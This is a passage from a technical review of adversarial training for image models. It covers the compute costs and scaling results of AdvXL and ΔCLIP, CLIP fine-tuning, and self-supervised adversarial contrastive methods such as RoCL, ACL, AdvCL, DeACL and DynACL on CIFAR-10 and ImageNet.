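The method depends on its second stage, fine-tuning at 224 pixels. Before fine-tuning, the network pretrained at 112 pixels had 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy, and fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. Using the same compute for more pretraining did much worse. Most of the gain seems to come from the larger images and the extra training, not from the stronger attack. Fine-tuning with only PGD-1 reached 50.6% robust accuracy, and PGD-3 added 1.9 points but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0%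 to 73.0%.

These ablations use PGD-20, a weaker test than AutoAttack. PGD-10 did not reveal the weakness of Debenedetti and colleagues' one-step XCiT-L12, so the finding that one step is enough for pretraining calls for some caution. The PGD-3 fine-tuning makes a similar undetected failure less likely.

Shrinking the images also rules out some architectures. Swin computes attention inside windows of 7 by 7 positions, but with a 112-pixel input its last stage has only 3 by 3 positions, so Wang and colleagues couldn't train it without changing the design. ConvNeXt worked with the same schedule.

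### How much the schedule saves on billions of images

For the largest AdvXL models, ViT-H and ViT-g, Wang and colleagues went further. They pretrained on 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels with PGD-2, and then fine-tuned on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels with PGD-3. These networks use 14-pixel patches, so the three image sizes have 36, 256 and 576 patches. Multiplying images by patches by passes gives the cost:

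- Pretraining: 5.12 billion × 36 × 3 ≈ 553 billion
- Fine-tuning at 224 pixels: 38.4 million × 256 × 4 ≈ 39 billion
- Fine-tuning at 336 pixels: 6.4 million × 576 × 4 ≈ 15 billion

The total is about 607 billion. Training on all 5.12 billion images at 224 pixels with PGD-3 would take 5.12 billion × 256 × 4 ≈ 5,243 billion, which is 8.6 times as much.

Wang and colleagues report a much larger reduction in compute, about 20-fold, and say the full-strength run would have needed about 250 times the compute of the previous best model. The patch count implies about 100 times that model's compute. The 20-fold figure is close to the ratio of 19 that results if "full resolution" means 336 pixels, but the rest of the paper uses the phrase to mean 224. Their conclusion also mentions a speedup of "over 5×", while their own schedule at 224 pixels gives a factor of nearly nine.

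Reducing pretraining compute helps more as the dataset grows. In the ViT-g run, fine-tuning used less than 1% of the images and about 9% of the compute. In the ViT-B run on ImageNet alone, fine-tuning used nearly as much compute as pretraining, so reducing pretraining compute helped less.

### The compute bills

Wang and colleagues give the compute of each run in GFLOPs, billions of arithmetic operations. Nearly all their totals match the rule above if each pass is counted as a forward pass only, without the backward pass. The true number of operations is therefore more than twice as high, but the ratios between adversarial runs are about right. The table uses their unit, and entries marked ≈ are estimates from the same formula for the image encoder only.

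| Run | Images and attack | Compute (10¹⁰ GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-L | 2.6 million at 224 pixels, PGD-10 | ≈ 0.2 |
| AdvXL ViT-B, ImageNet only | 256 million at 112 pixels, PGD-1; 38.4 million at 224, PGD-3 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | 320 million at 224 pixels, PGD-3 | 2.0 |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 384 million at 224 pixels, PGD-3 | 5.3 |
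| AdvXL ViT-H | 5.12 billion at 84 pixels, PGD-2, then fine-tuning | 39.6 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | same as ViT-H | 63.4 |
| Original CLIP ViT-L, no attack | 12.8 billion at 224 pixels | ≈ 100 |
| ΔCLIP-H | 5.12 billion at 112 pixels, PGD-2; 512 million at 224, PGD-3; 128 million at 336, PGD-4 | ≈ 120 |

The compute figure for Singh and colleagues excludes the ordinary training that produced their starting weights. Before AdvXL, Swin-L held the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet. AdvXL's ViT-g took about 12 times as much compute to train as Swin-L and raised the record by 11.4 percentage points.

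*Double Visual Defense* trains a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start, using about as much compute as the original, undefended CLIP. The attack multiplies the passes per image by three to five, but ΔCLIP saw fewer than half as many images, most of them small. The last two training stages use 11% of the images but almost half the compute, because they use higher resolution and more attack steps. The text encoder adds little compute because it is frozen and the attack doesn't change the captions. AdvXL also trains against a frozen text encoder, and its accuracy barely changed with the encoder's size.

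Wang and colleagues report that training ΔCLIP took about a week on a "TPU v4-512 pod", a group of Google's AI processors. On Google's cloud service, the number in the pod's name is the number of cores, and each chip has two, so the pod probably had 256 chips and the training probably took about 43,000 chip-hours. They also trained a LLaVA on adversarial images, with ΔCLIP as its image encoder, which took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics processors (GPUs).

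### Fine-tuning an existing CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning takes far less compute than adversarial training from scratch because it starts with a trained network. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made CLIP's ViT-L image encoder robust with two epochs on ImageNet using PGD-10. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. Counting passes gives a similar figure. Two epochs at eleven passes per image make 28 million passes, or 0.22% of the 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 epochs on 400 million images. They gave TeCoA, an earlier fine-tuning method, the same compute budget. TeCoA's original recipe used ten epochs with PGD-2, which is 30 passes per training image instead of 22, but on a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, which needs much less compute per pass.

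*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports training times for this route, also using two epochs and PGD-10. A CLIP ViT-B with 16-pixel patches took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU, and a ViT-L took about six days on four. By the rule, the ViT-L should need less than five times as much compute, but it took nearly 60 times as many GPU-hours. The larger run must have been much less efficient, for reasons other than the number of passes. The method also needs a caption for each ImageNet image, which an 8-billion-parameter model writes beforehand.

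By a rough estimate, AdvXL's ViT-g would take about 530 days to train on a single A100 at the ViT-B's pace, and about 6,600 days at the ViT-L's. Wang and colleagues describe training at this scale as taking thousands of TPU- or GPU-days.

For small images, a single consumer GPU is enough. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) estimates from the time per step that 40 epochs of adversarial training of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 take about 4.9 hours on one RTX 4090. In the same comparison, updating fewer weights didn't make training faster. LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it, lowered peak memory from 6.6 to 6.1 GiB but raised the time to 7.1 hours. The paper's own method, which updates only a subset of the weights, used 5.6 GiB and took as long as training all of them, because it still computes every gradient.

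### Other savings, and costs outside the table

Some researchers try to use fewer attack steps on the images that need them least. One approach stops the attack early for individual images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) criticizes this because hard images may then get too weak an attack, and proposes attacking only the images near the boundary between classes or those that matter most for the weight update. An image that isn't attacked needs one pass instead of k + 1, so skipping the attack on half the images in a PGD-10 run lowers the average from eleven passes to six.

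Single-step training seems the simplest way to save compute, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) argues that many "fast" methods take a lot of uncounted compute to tune, often because researchers need many trial runs to avoid this collapse. None of the figures above includes trial runs. The fine-tuning figures are incomplete for the same reason. Schlarmann and colleagues chose their learning rate and weight decay on a ViT-B, because searching with the ViT-L would have taken too much compute, and then used the same settings for the larger model. Those settings may not suit the ViT-L, since settings carried over badly between the ImageNet recipes.

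Evaluation also adds to the compute required. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* runs AutoAttack on only 1,000 images per dataset because it takes so much compute. Attacks on multimodal language models are even slower, since every attack step also runs through the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested attacks on 200 samples per dataset. An earlier single-precision attack took 5 hours and 8 minutes on average, while their ensemble took 40 minutes and was stronger. Like APGD-Ensemble, it runs the compute-heavy steps only on images that earlier steps failed to break.

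### Who can pay

A student with one good GPU can adversarially fine-tune a ViT-B CLIP in a day, but training an ImageNet classifier from random weights takes a lab with a server or two. Training Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B takes 2.0 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. At the same GFLOPs per hour as the ViT-B, that would take about 400 A100-hours, or two days on eight GPUs, and Swin-L would take about 1,000 hours. Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-L is in the same range if six days on four GPUs is typical.

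Academic groups have reached the billion-image scale with outside help. The university group that developed AdvXL acknowledges computing support from Google, through its TPU Research Cloud and Google Cloud research credits, and from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *Double Visual Defense* came out of its lead author's internship at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Even Schlarmann and colleagues used the Center for AI Safety's cluster.

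Most people who want a robust backbone don't have to pay to train one. Wang and colleagues have released the weights of AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g under a licence that permits commercial use, and Schlarmann and colleagues have published their fine-tuned CLIP encoders. Users only have to pay for adapting these models to their own tasks.

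## How much robustness do bigger models and more data buy?

AdvXL's low-compute first stage made it practical to scale the network, dataset and training length far beyond earlier ImageNet runs. Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 from 52.5% with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet to 68.2% with a ViT-H trained on over a billion web images. Most of the runs change several things at once, so it takes care to work out which change produced which gain.

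### Captions in place of labels

Adversarial training on a classification task needs a label for every image, and the supply of labelled images is limited. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images in some 19,000 classes. Web datasets are far larger but have captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues used two of them: LAION-400M, with 400 million image-caption pairs, and DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion pairs filtered from 12.8 billion candidates.

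To train on captions, they put CLIP's contrastive loss L inside the usual min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta_I}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f^I, f^T, I_i+\delta_i, T_i\big)$$

I_i is an image, T_i is its caption, and δ_i is the attacker's change to the image. Training updates only θ_I, the weights of the image encoder f^I. The frozen text encoder f^T comes from an existing CLIP-style model trained without attacks, so its caption vectors are usable targets from the start. The attack raises the contrastive loss by pushing each image's vector away from its own caption and toward the other captions in the batch.

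As in zero-shot classification, the caption vectors act as classifier weights, but the classes change with every batch. On ImageNet, an attacker can push a photo of a dog toward any of 999 fixed wrong classes. Here the wrong answers are the other captions in the batch, which might describe a wedding, a tractor and another dog. Wang and colleagues expect this to teach the network relationships between categories that a fixed list of classes leaves out.

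### Network, data and schedule

The table lists their scaling runs. "Images seen" counts repeats and covers pretraining only. Every network then had the same short fine-tuning at 224 pixels. Compute is in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, as before, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

| Network | Pretraining data | Images seen | Compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
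| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
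| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet, and the number after the slash is the patch size in pixels.

When models are trained only on ImageNet-1K, increasing their size soon adds little robustness. ViT-L gained 2.2 points of robust accuracy over ViT-B with about 3.4 times the compute. ViT-H used about 3.4 times as much compute as ViT-L and gained only 0.2 points, although its clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

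Two ViT-L runs differ only in their data. Both trained on 256 million images, counting repeats, but one used each ImageNet-1K image about 200 times, while the other used each ImageNet-21K image about 20 times. The more varied ImageNet-21K data raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.0 point with no extra training compute.

Training three times as long on ImageNet-21K then added another 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found diminishing returns from a longer schedule for ViT-L on ImageNet-1K. Longer training seems to help as long as the network isn't seeing the same images over and over.

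With the larger dataset and longer schedule, ViT-H beat ViT-L by 2.2 points instead of 0.2. A larger network can fit a small training set more closely without doing better on new images, and ViT-H probably used much of its extra capacity this way on ImageNet-1K. The larger dataset has ten times as many distinct images, so ViT-H could learn more that carries over to new ones.

ViT-H and ViT-L differed in more than size in this comparison. ViT-H always pretrained with two attack steps where ViT-L used one, and on ImageNet-21K it trained on smaller images (84 pixels instead of 112). Neither difference is likely to explain ViT-H's larger lead. For ViT-B, a second attack step hardly changed the results and smaller images lowered them, so ViT-H was probably at a disadvantage. A bigger problem is that the larger dataset came with a longer training schedule, so we can't tell whether ViT-H would have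 beaten ViT-L by as much on ImageNet-21K with the shorter one.

The table also hints at how to use a fixed compute budget. ViT-L on LAION-400M and ViT-H on ImageNet-21K took about the same compute (8.8 and 8.1), but robust accuracy was 1.7 points higher for ViT-L, the smaller network trained on more data. Data, schedule and network size all changed in the two web-scale runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each.

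### The ImageNet record

For their final models, Wang and colleagues added a brief third training stage at 336 pixels, then tested with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255 on the 5,000 RobustBench images. Their ViT-g/14, with about one billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy. The previous best model, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, reached 78.9% and 59.6%.

The best earlier networks trained only on ImageNet-1K had clustered just below 60% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem reached 59.4% when tested at 320 pixels, using about a third of Swin-L's adversarial training compute. AdvXL's recipe is no better than theirs at this scale. Its ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K reached 52.5% under PGD-20, while Singh and colleagues' ViT-B, with a modified stem and clean-trained starting weights, reached 54.7% under the stronger AutoAttack. AdvXL's record therefore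 comes from scale, which its recipe made computationally feasible.

Scaling up also shrank the gap between clean and robust accuracy, from 19.3 points for Swin-L to 12.9 for ViT-g. This fits the view of Zhao and colleagues that the trade-off partly reflects a shortage of data. The trade-off hasn't disappeared, though. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. The best ordinary model of any architecture in the comparison reached 91.0% clean accuracy, 7.1 points above AdvXL's ViT-g.

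### An error in the parameter count

Wang and colleagues' results table lists ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, which is almost certainly a mistake. ViT-H and ViT-g trained on the same number of images, at the same sizes and with the same attack steps, so their compute should be roughly proportional to their parameters. ViT-g has 1,013 million parameters, and the compute figures are 39.6 for ViT-H and 63.4 for ViT-g. This gives

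$$1013 \times \frac{39.6}{63.4} \approx 633 \text{ million},$$

which is the size of a standard ViT-H. A standard ViT-L has about 304 million. The paper's text has a similar slip, putting ViT-L and ViT-H at about two and four times the size of ViT-B when the real ratios are about 3.5 and 7.

The corrected parameter counts show that ViT-g is 1.6 times the size of ViT-H, not 3.3 times. Robust accuracy rose from 69.8% with ViT-H to 71.0% with ViT-g, a gain of about 60 test images, while clean accuracy stayed at 83.9%. This is the only web-scale comparison in which just the network changed, and the gain was small.

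### ConvNeXt leads early, ViT leads late

Wang and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt with the same two-stage schedule. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B had higher robust accuracy than ViT-B under PGD-20 (54.2% vs. 52.5%). On LAION-400M, ViT-L had higher robust accuracy than ConvNeXt-L (62.2% vs. 58.5%), and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. A plausible explanation is that the assumptions built into a convolutional network matter less once a ViT has hundreds of millions of images to learn from.

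However, the large-scale comparison also gives the transformer a size advantage. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B are nearly the same size, but ViT-L has about 304 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million. By the paper's compute figures, a pass through ViT-L also takes about 1.7 times as much computation. Part of ViT-L's 3.7-point lead may come from its size, so these runs don't show that ConvNeXt scales worse.

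### Does the record still stand in 2026?

The ImageNet list on RobustBench, the usual place to check, is out of date. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 30 models there, none newer than 2024. The most robust was a Swin-L modified with MeanSparse, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvXL's ViT-g would be almost nine points ahead, so the list evidently doesn't include AdvXL.

Even the 62.12% on ImageNet may be too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse takes a trained network and, without retraining it, inserts an operation that suppresses small variations in the features. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists two such networks with AutoAttack accuracies of 75.28% and 72.08%. Attacks adapted to the inserted operation reduce these to 73.10% and 68.94%, below the 73.71% and 71.07% of the unmodified networks.

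Researchers who choose models from the leaderboard can easily miss AdvXL. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well robust classifiers predict human judgments and still described Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as state of the art. It lists Swin-L at 62.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% on RobustBench, because it used a different sample of only 1,000 test images. With so few images, a difference of two or three points can be chance.

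We found no result above 71.0% from 2025 or 2026, but one could exist without appearing on the leaderboard. The developers measured the 71.0% themselves. Wang and colleagues published their AutoAttack script and the weights, so anyone with enough compute can check it.

### Will the gains continue?

Scaling-law studies fit a formula to many training runs and extrapolate from it. The ones on adversarial training are fairly pessimistic, but they cover CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, not ImageNet. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks and found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew only as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute turns 60% into 61.4%. They used at most one million extra synthetic images, however, so this is mostly a law for adding compute without adding much data. *Adversarial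 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* let the data grow as well, up to 100 million synthetic images in the runs used for fitting. In its simplest form, the formula for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is a remainder that no amount of scaling removes. With good synthetic data, the best N and D for a given budget both grow roughly as the square root of compute. This agrees with AdvXL's result that network and dataset should grow together. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found the converse for certified robustness, where a proof guarantees the prediction: more data eventually stops helping if the network stays the same size.

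The formula predicts that CIFAR-10 accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting to human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the study's best network needed. That network reached 73.71% and still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026.

Part of the ceiling seems to come from the test itself. Three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. Assuming the people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The study counted 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like another class. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The evidence is limited because there were only three human raters, all from the research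 team, but it casts doubt on whether 100% is a sensible target.

The ceiling on ImageNet is unclear. The usual perturbation budget there is half as large, so attacks should produce fewer invalid images, but many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart even without an attack. The scaling-law study lists vision transformers on ImageNet as a case that still needs testing.

AdvXL's runs are the best reason to expect further gains. Between ViT-B on ImageNet-1K and ViT-H on DataComp-1B, robust accuracy rose by about 2.5 points for each doubling of compute, with no sign of slowing at the end of that range. Ordinary training has already produced vision transformers with 22 billion parameters, more than 20 times the size of ViT-g.

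The supply of good images may run out sooner. The largest runs processed 5.12 billion images, about four passes over DataComp-1B. If extra passes help less and less, as they did on ImageNet-1K, the next large gain will need new images. Their quality may matter as much as their number. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, nearly all without adversarial training, on attacks such as geometric masks and changes of style. The most robust, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated dataset and slightly beat models trained on about 155 times as much data. These attacks have no ℓ∞ limit, so the result is only suggestive for adversarial training.

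Growing the network alone would probably yield less than AdvXL's average of 2.5 points per doubling of compute, since the step from ViT-H to ViT-g yielded about 1.8. If data and network grow together and that average holds, five more points would take about four times the compute of ViT-g, or around two and a half times the estimated compute of the original CLIP ViT-L.

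## Can robust features be learned without labels?

AdvXL replaced class labels with captions, but someone still had to write text for every image. Self-supervised learning trains on images alone. On CIFAR-10, it has produced encoders about as robust as networks of the same size trained adversarially with labels. On ImageNet, encoders pretrained without labels have become strongly robust only after a long second stage of adversarial training with labels.

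### An attack that needs no label

Most of this research builds on contrastive learning. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two random variants of every image, called views, by cropping, recolouring and flipping it. An encoder, followed by a small extra network called a projector, turns each view into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of two views of the same image together and pushes them away from the vectors of other images. For a view with vector z, the loss is

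$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_m e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z_m^-)/\tau}}$$

Here z⁺ is the vector of the other view of the same image, the z_m⁻ are the vectors of views of other images, and sim is cosine similarity. The loss is otherwise the same as CLIP's, with a second view in place of the caption. In a batch of 512 images, the loss compares each view with the other view of the same image and with 1,022 views of other images. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the encoder.

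An ordinary attack raises the classification loss, so it needs the correct label. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, had the attack raise the contrastive loss instead. The attack starts from one augmented view of an image, t(x), and takes PGD steps that move its embedding away from that of the other view, t′(x), and toward those of views of other images. If the attack succeeds, the encoder mistakes one image for another.

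Their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), then trains the encoder with the attacked view as an extra partner:

$$L = \ell\big(t(x);\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{adv}\}\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(t(x)^{adv};\{t'(x)\}\big)$$

The braces list the views that the loss pulls toward the view before the semicolon. The λ term separately pulls the attacked view and t′(x) together.

### Three ways to test the encoder

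An encoder trained without labels has no classes, so researchers have to attach a linear classifier and train it with labels before they can measure accuracy. They use three tests:

- A linear probe uses clean images, so any robustness comes from the label-free pretraining.
- An adversarial linear probe trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated with labels, and the encoder stays frozen.
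- Adversarial full fine-tuning updates all the pretrained weights by adversarial training with labels.

These papers skip ordinary full fine-tuning on clean images because it doesn't preserve robustness.

Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, against PGD-20 attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255. With a linear probe, SimCLR had 0.6% robust accuracy and RoCL had 40.3%, compared with 44.5% for supervised adversarial training. An adversarial linear probe raised RoCL to 47.7%, and they concluded that label-free training could match supervised training.

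RoCL's accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, measured 26.1% with a linear probe. Two other papers give 28.4% and 23.4%. The clean and PGD figures for RoCL on CIFAR-10 are the same in both of those papers, so one of their AutoAttack figures is probably a copying error. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 had lowered RoCL's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so a longer run of the same attack didn't reveal how much PGD overestimated its robustness.

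From here on, CIFAR-10 figures are AutoAttack accuracies at ℓ∞ 8/255 for a ResNet-18 with a linear probe, unless the text names another test.

### Which views to attack

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. They compared three ways of adding the attack to SimCLR: attack both views, attack one and leave the other clean, or compute one loss on a clean pair and another on an attacked pair and add them. The combined loss worked best:

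$$L = \ell(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_j) + \ell(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\;\tilde{x}_j+\delta_j)$$

The two x̃ are views of the same image. As in AdvProp, clean and attacked images share all weights except those in the batch normalization layers. Jiang and colleagues keep the batch normalization layers for attacked images after training. ACL reached 37.6% in Luo and colleagues' tests, 11 points above RoCL.

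Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted better starting weights for supervised adversarial training. Starting from ACL weights instead of random ones raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 49.4% to 52.8%. With the much larger Wide-ResNet-34-10, the gain shrank to 1.3 points.

### Attacking the whole image

RoCL and ACL attack the cropped images used in contrastive learning, which often show only a small part of the original, whereas an attacker at test time alters the full image. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* points out this mismatch and proposes AdvCL, which attacks the original image x and uses the result as a third view.

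AdvCL makes two other changes. It adds a fourth view, x_h, that contains only the high frequencies of the image, which are its edges and fine texture. Attackers tend to concentrate their changes there. It also creates substitute labels, called pseudo-labels, by running all the images through another pretrained encoder and grouping the resulting features with k-means clustering. The cluster number c then takes the place of a class label in an ordinary adversarial training loss:

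$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta,x_h\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{CE}(x+\delta',c)$$

τ₁(x) and τ₂(x) are the usual two views, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. Training minimizes the sum. The pseudo-labels address a difference between the pretraining task and the final one. The contrastive loss treats every image as its own class, so it pushes two pictures of dogs apart, while a classifier has to put them together.

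AdvCL gained the most robustness from attacking the whole image. Its linear-probe accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 43.5% with ACL's choice of views to 50.2% when it attacked the original image instead. The high-frequency view added 0.3 points. Removing the pseudo-labels from the full method lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 3.1.

AdvCL led supervised training by six points under PGD-20 (50.5% to 44.4%) but by only 0.4 points under AutoAttack (42.6% to 42.2%).

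The encoder that supplied the pseudo-labels had also been trained on ImageNet, so AdvCL benefited from over a million extra images. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.6% to 37.5%, no better than ACL's. In AdvCL's own ablation, however, the same replacement left PGD accuracy at 50.1% when both encoders sorted the images into ten clusters. Clean accuracy also fell by more than seven points in Luo and colleagues' runs but not in the ablation, so the difference between PGD and AutoAttack can't fully explain the discrepancy.

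### Why strong augmentation hurts

Contrastive learning depends on strong augmentation because it makes views of different images from the same class look alike, which leads the encoder to group them. But Luo and colleagues found that strong augmentation harms robustness.

Strongly altered training images look unlike test images, so robustness around them carries over less well to test images. Using a statistical measure of distance, Luo and colleagues found that augmented training images were six times as far from test images with contrastive augmentation as with the mild augmentation of supervised adversarial training.

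Strong augmentation can also make classes impossible to separate. With mild augmentation, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't turn both into the same image. Strong augmentation can crop an image to a tenth of its area, about 10 by 10 pixels. Some crops of a bird and a cat are both completely black, so no classifier can label both correctly.

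Weaker augmentation isn't enough to solve the problem, because the encoder then learns poorer features. ACL did best at about half strength, with 41.8%, compared with 46.2% for supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, instead starts at full strength and lowers it in small steps during training:

$$s(t) = 1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

Here t is the current epoch, T the total number of epochs, and K the number of epochs between steps. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength s falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. As it falls, the loss gives more weight to the attacked pair and less to the clean pair. This raised ACL from 37.6% to 45.0%.

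An extended version, DynACL++, then clusters the images using the network's own features and trains adversarially on the clusters for about 25 epochs, reaching 46.5%. In a comparison of longer runs, supervised adversarial training began to overfit after epoch 100 and eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy. DynACL was still improving at epoch 2,000.

### Ordinary pretraining first, robustness second

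The year before, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, had dealt with the same conflict by splitting training into two stages. Their method, DeACL, first trains an encoder f₁ with ordinary SimCLR and strong augmentation. It then freezes f₁ and trains a second encoder f₂ with mild augmentation and the loss

$$L = d\big(f_2(x),f_1(x)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f_2(x^{adv}),f_2(x)\big)$$

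where d is a distance based on cosine similarity and λ is 2. The first part makes f₂ copy the ordinary encoder's output on clean images. The part with λ keeps the output of f₂ stable under attack. The attack itself moves f₂(x^adv) as far as possible from f₁(x), so the vector f₁(x) plays the role of a label.

Splitting the stages also saves compute. Suppose self-supervised learning needs M times as many epochs as supervised learning, and adversarial training makes each epoch N times as long. Combining them multiplies training time by M × N, while doing them in sequence multiplies it by about M + N. Zhang and colleagues use M = 10 and N = 7 as examples, which gives factors of 70 and about 17. They report 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 12.6 for AdvCL.

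DeACL reached 45.3%, but only 6.9% with strong augmentation in the robust stage, which supports Luo and colleagues' later diagnosis. It reached 34.8% with the small weight decay that RoCL and ACL had borrowed from ordinary self-supervised learning, so those earlier methods probably did worse partly because of their settings.

### The results side by side

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, in percent, except in the last column, which gives clean accuracy with a linear probe. The DeACL figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Luo and colleagues.

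| Pretraining | Linear probe | Adversarial linear probe | Adversarial full fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.2 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 84.4 |
| RoCL | 26.1 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 77.9 |
| ACL | 37.6 | 40.9 | 49.5 | 79.3 |
| AdvCL, CIFAR-10 only | 37.5 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 73.2 |
| AdvCL with ImageNet encoder | 42.6 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 80.9 |
| DeACL | 45.3 | not reported | 50.4 | 80.2 |
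| DynACL | 45.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 77.4 |
| DynACL++ | 46.5 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 79.8 |

The methods differ by up to 20 points with a linear probe but by less than six after adversarial full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning uses every label and can repair a weak encoder, so the linear probe is the better test of what an encoder learned without labels.

With a linear probe, DynACL++ beats the supervised network by 0.2 points of robust accuracy, or about 23 of 10,000 test images, but its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. The comparison also depends on how well the supervised baseline was tuned. Luo and colleagues' baseline scores 46.2% and the AdvCL paper's scores 42.2%, a larger difference than the gap between any two of DeACL, DynACL and DynACL++.

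### Why most experiments stay small

On ImageNet, ACL would take about 14 times as much compute as one of the best supervised recipes, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, for a network of the same size. ACL trains for 1,000 epochs, and in each epoch it processes two clean views and two attacked views of every image. An attacked view takes six passes with PGD-5, so each image takes 14 passes per epoch, or about 18 billion passes over the full training run. The ConvNeXt-B needed about 1.3 billion.

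Researchers working on ImageNet have mostly avoided this computation either by using masked-image pretraining, which processes only part of each image, or by adding robustness to an existing encoder.

### Masked images on ImageNet

In masked-image pretraining, the encoder receives only some patches of an image, and a small decoder reconstructs the rest. The standard method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides 75% of the patches, which saves most of the encoder's compute.

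Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, made this adversarial. Their attack changes the visible patches to raise the reconstruction error, and the network has to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked patches. The loss is

$$L = \|x-x_{re}\|^2+\lambda\,I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

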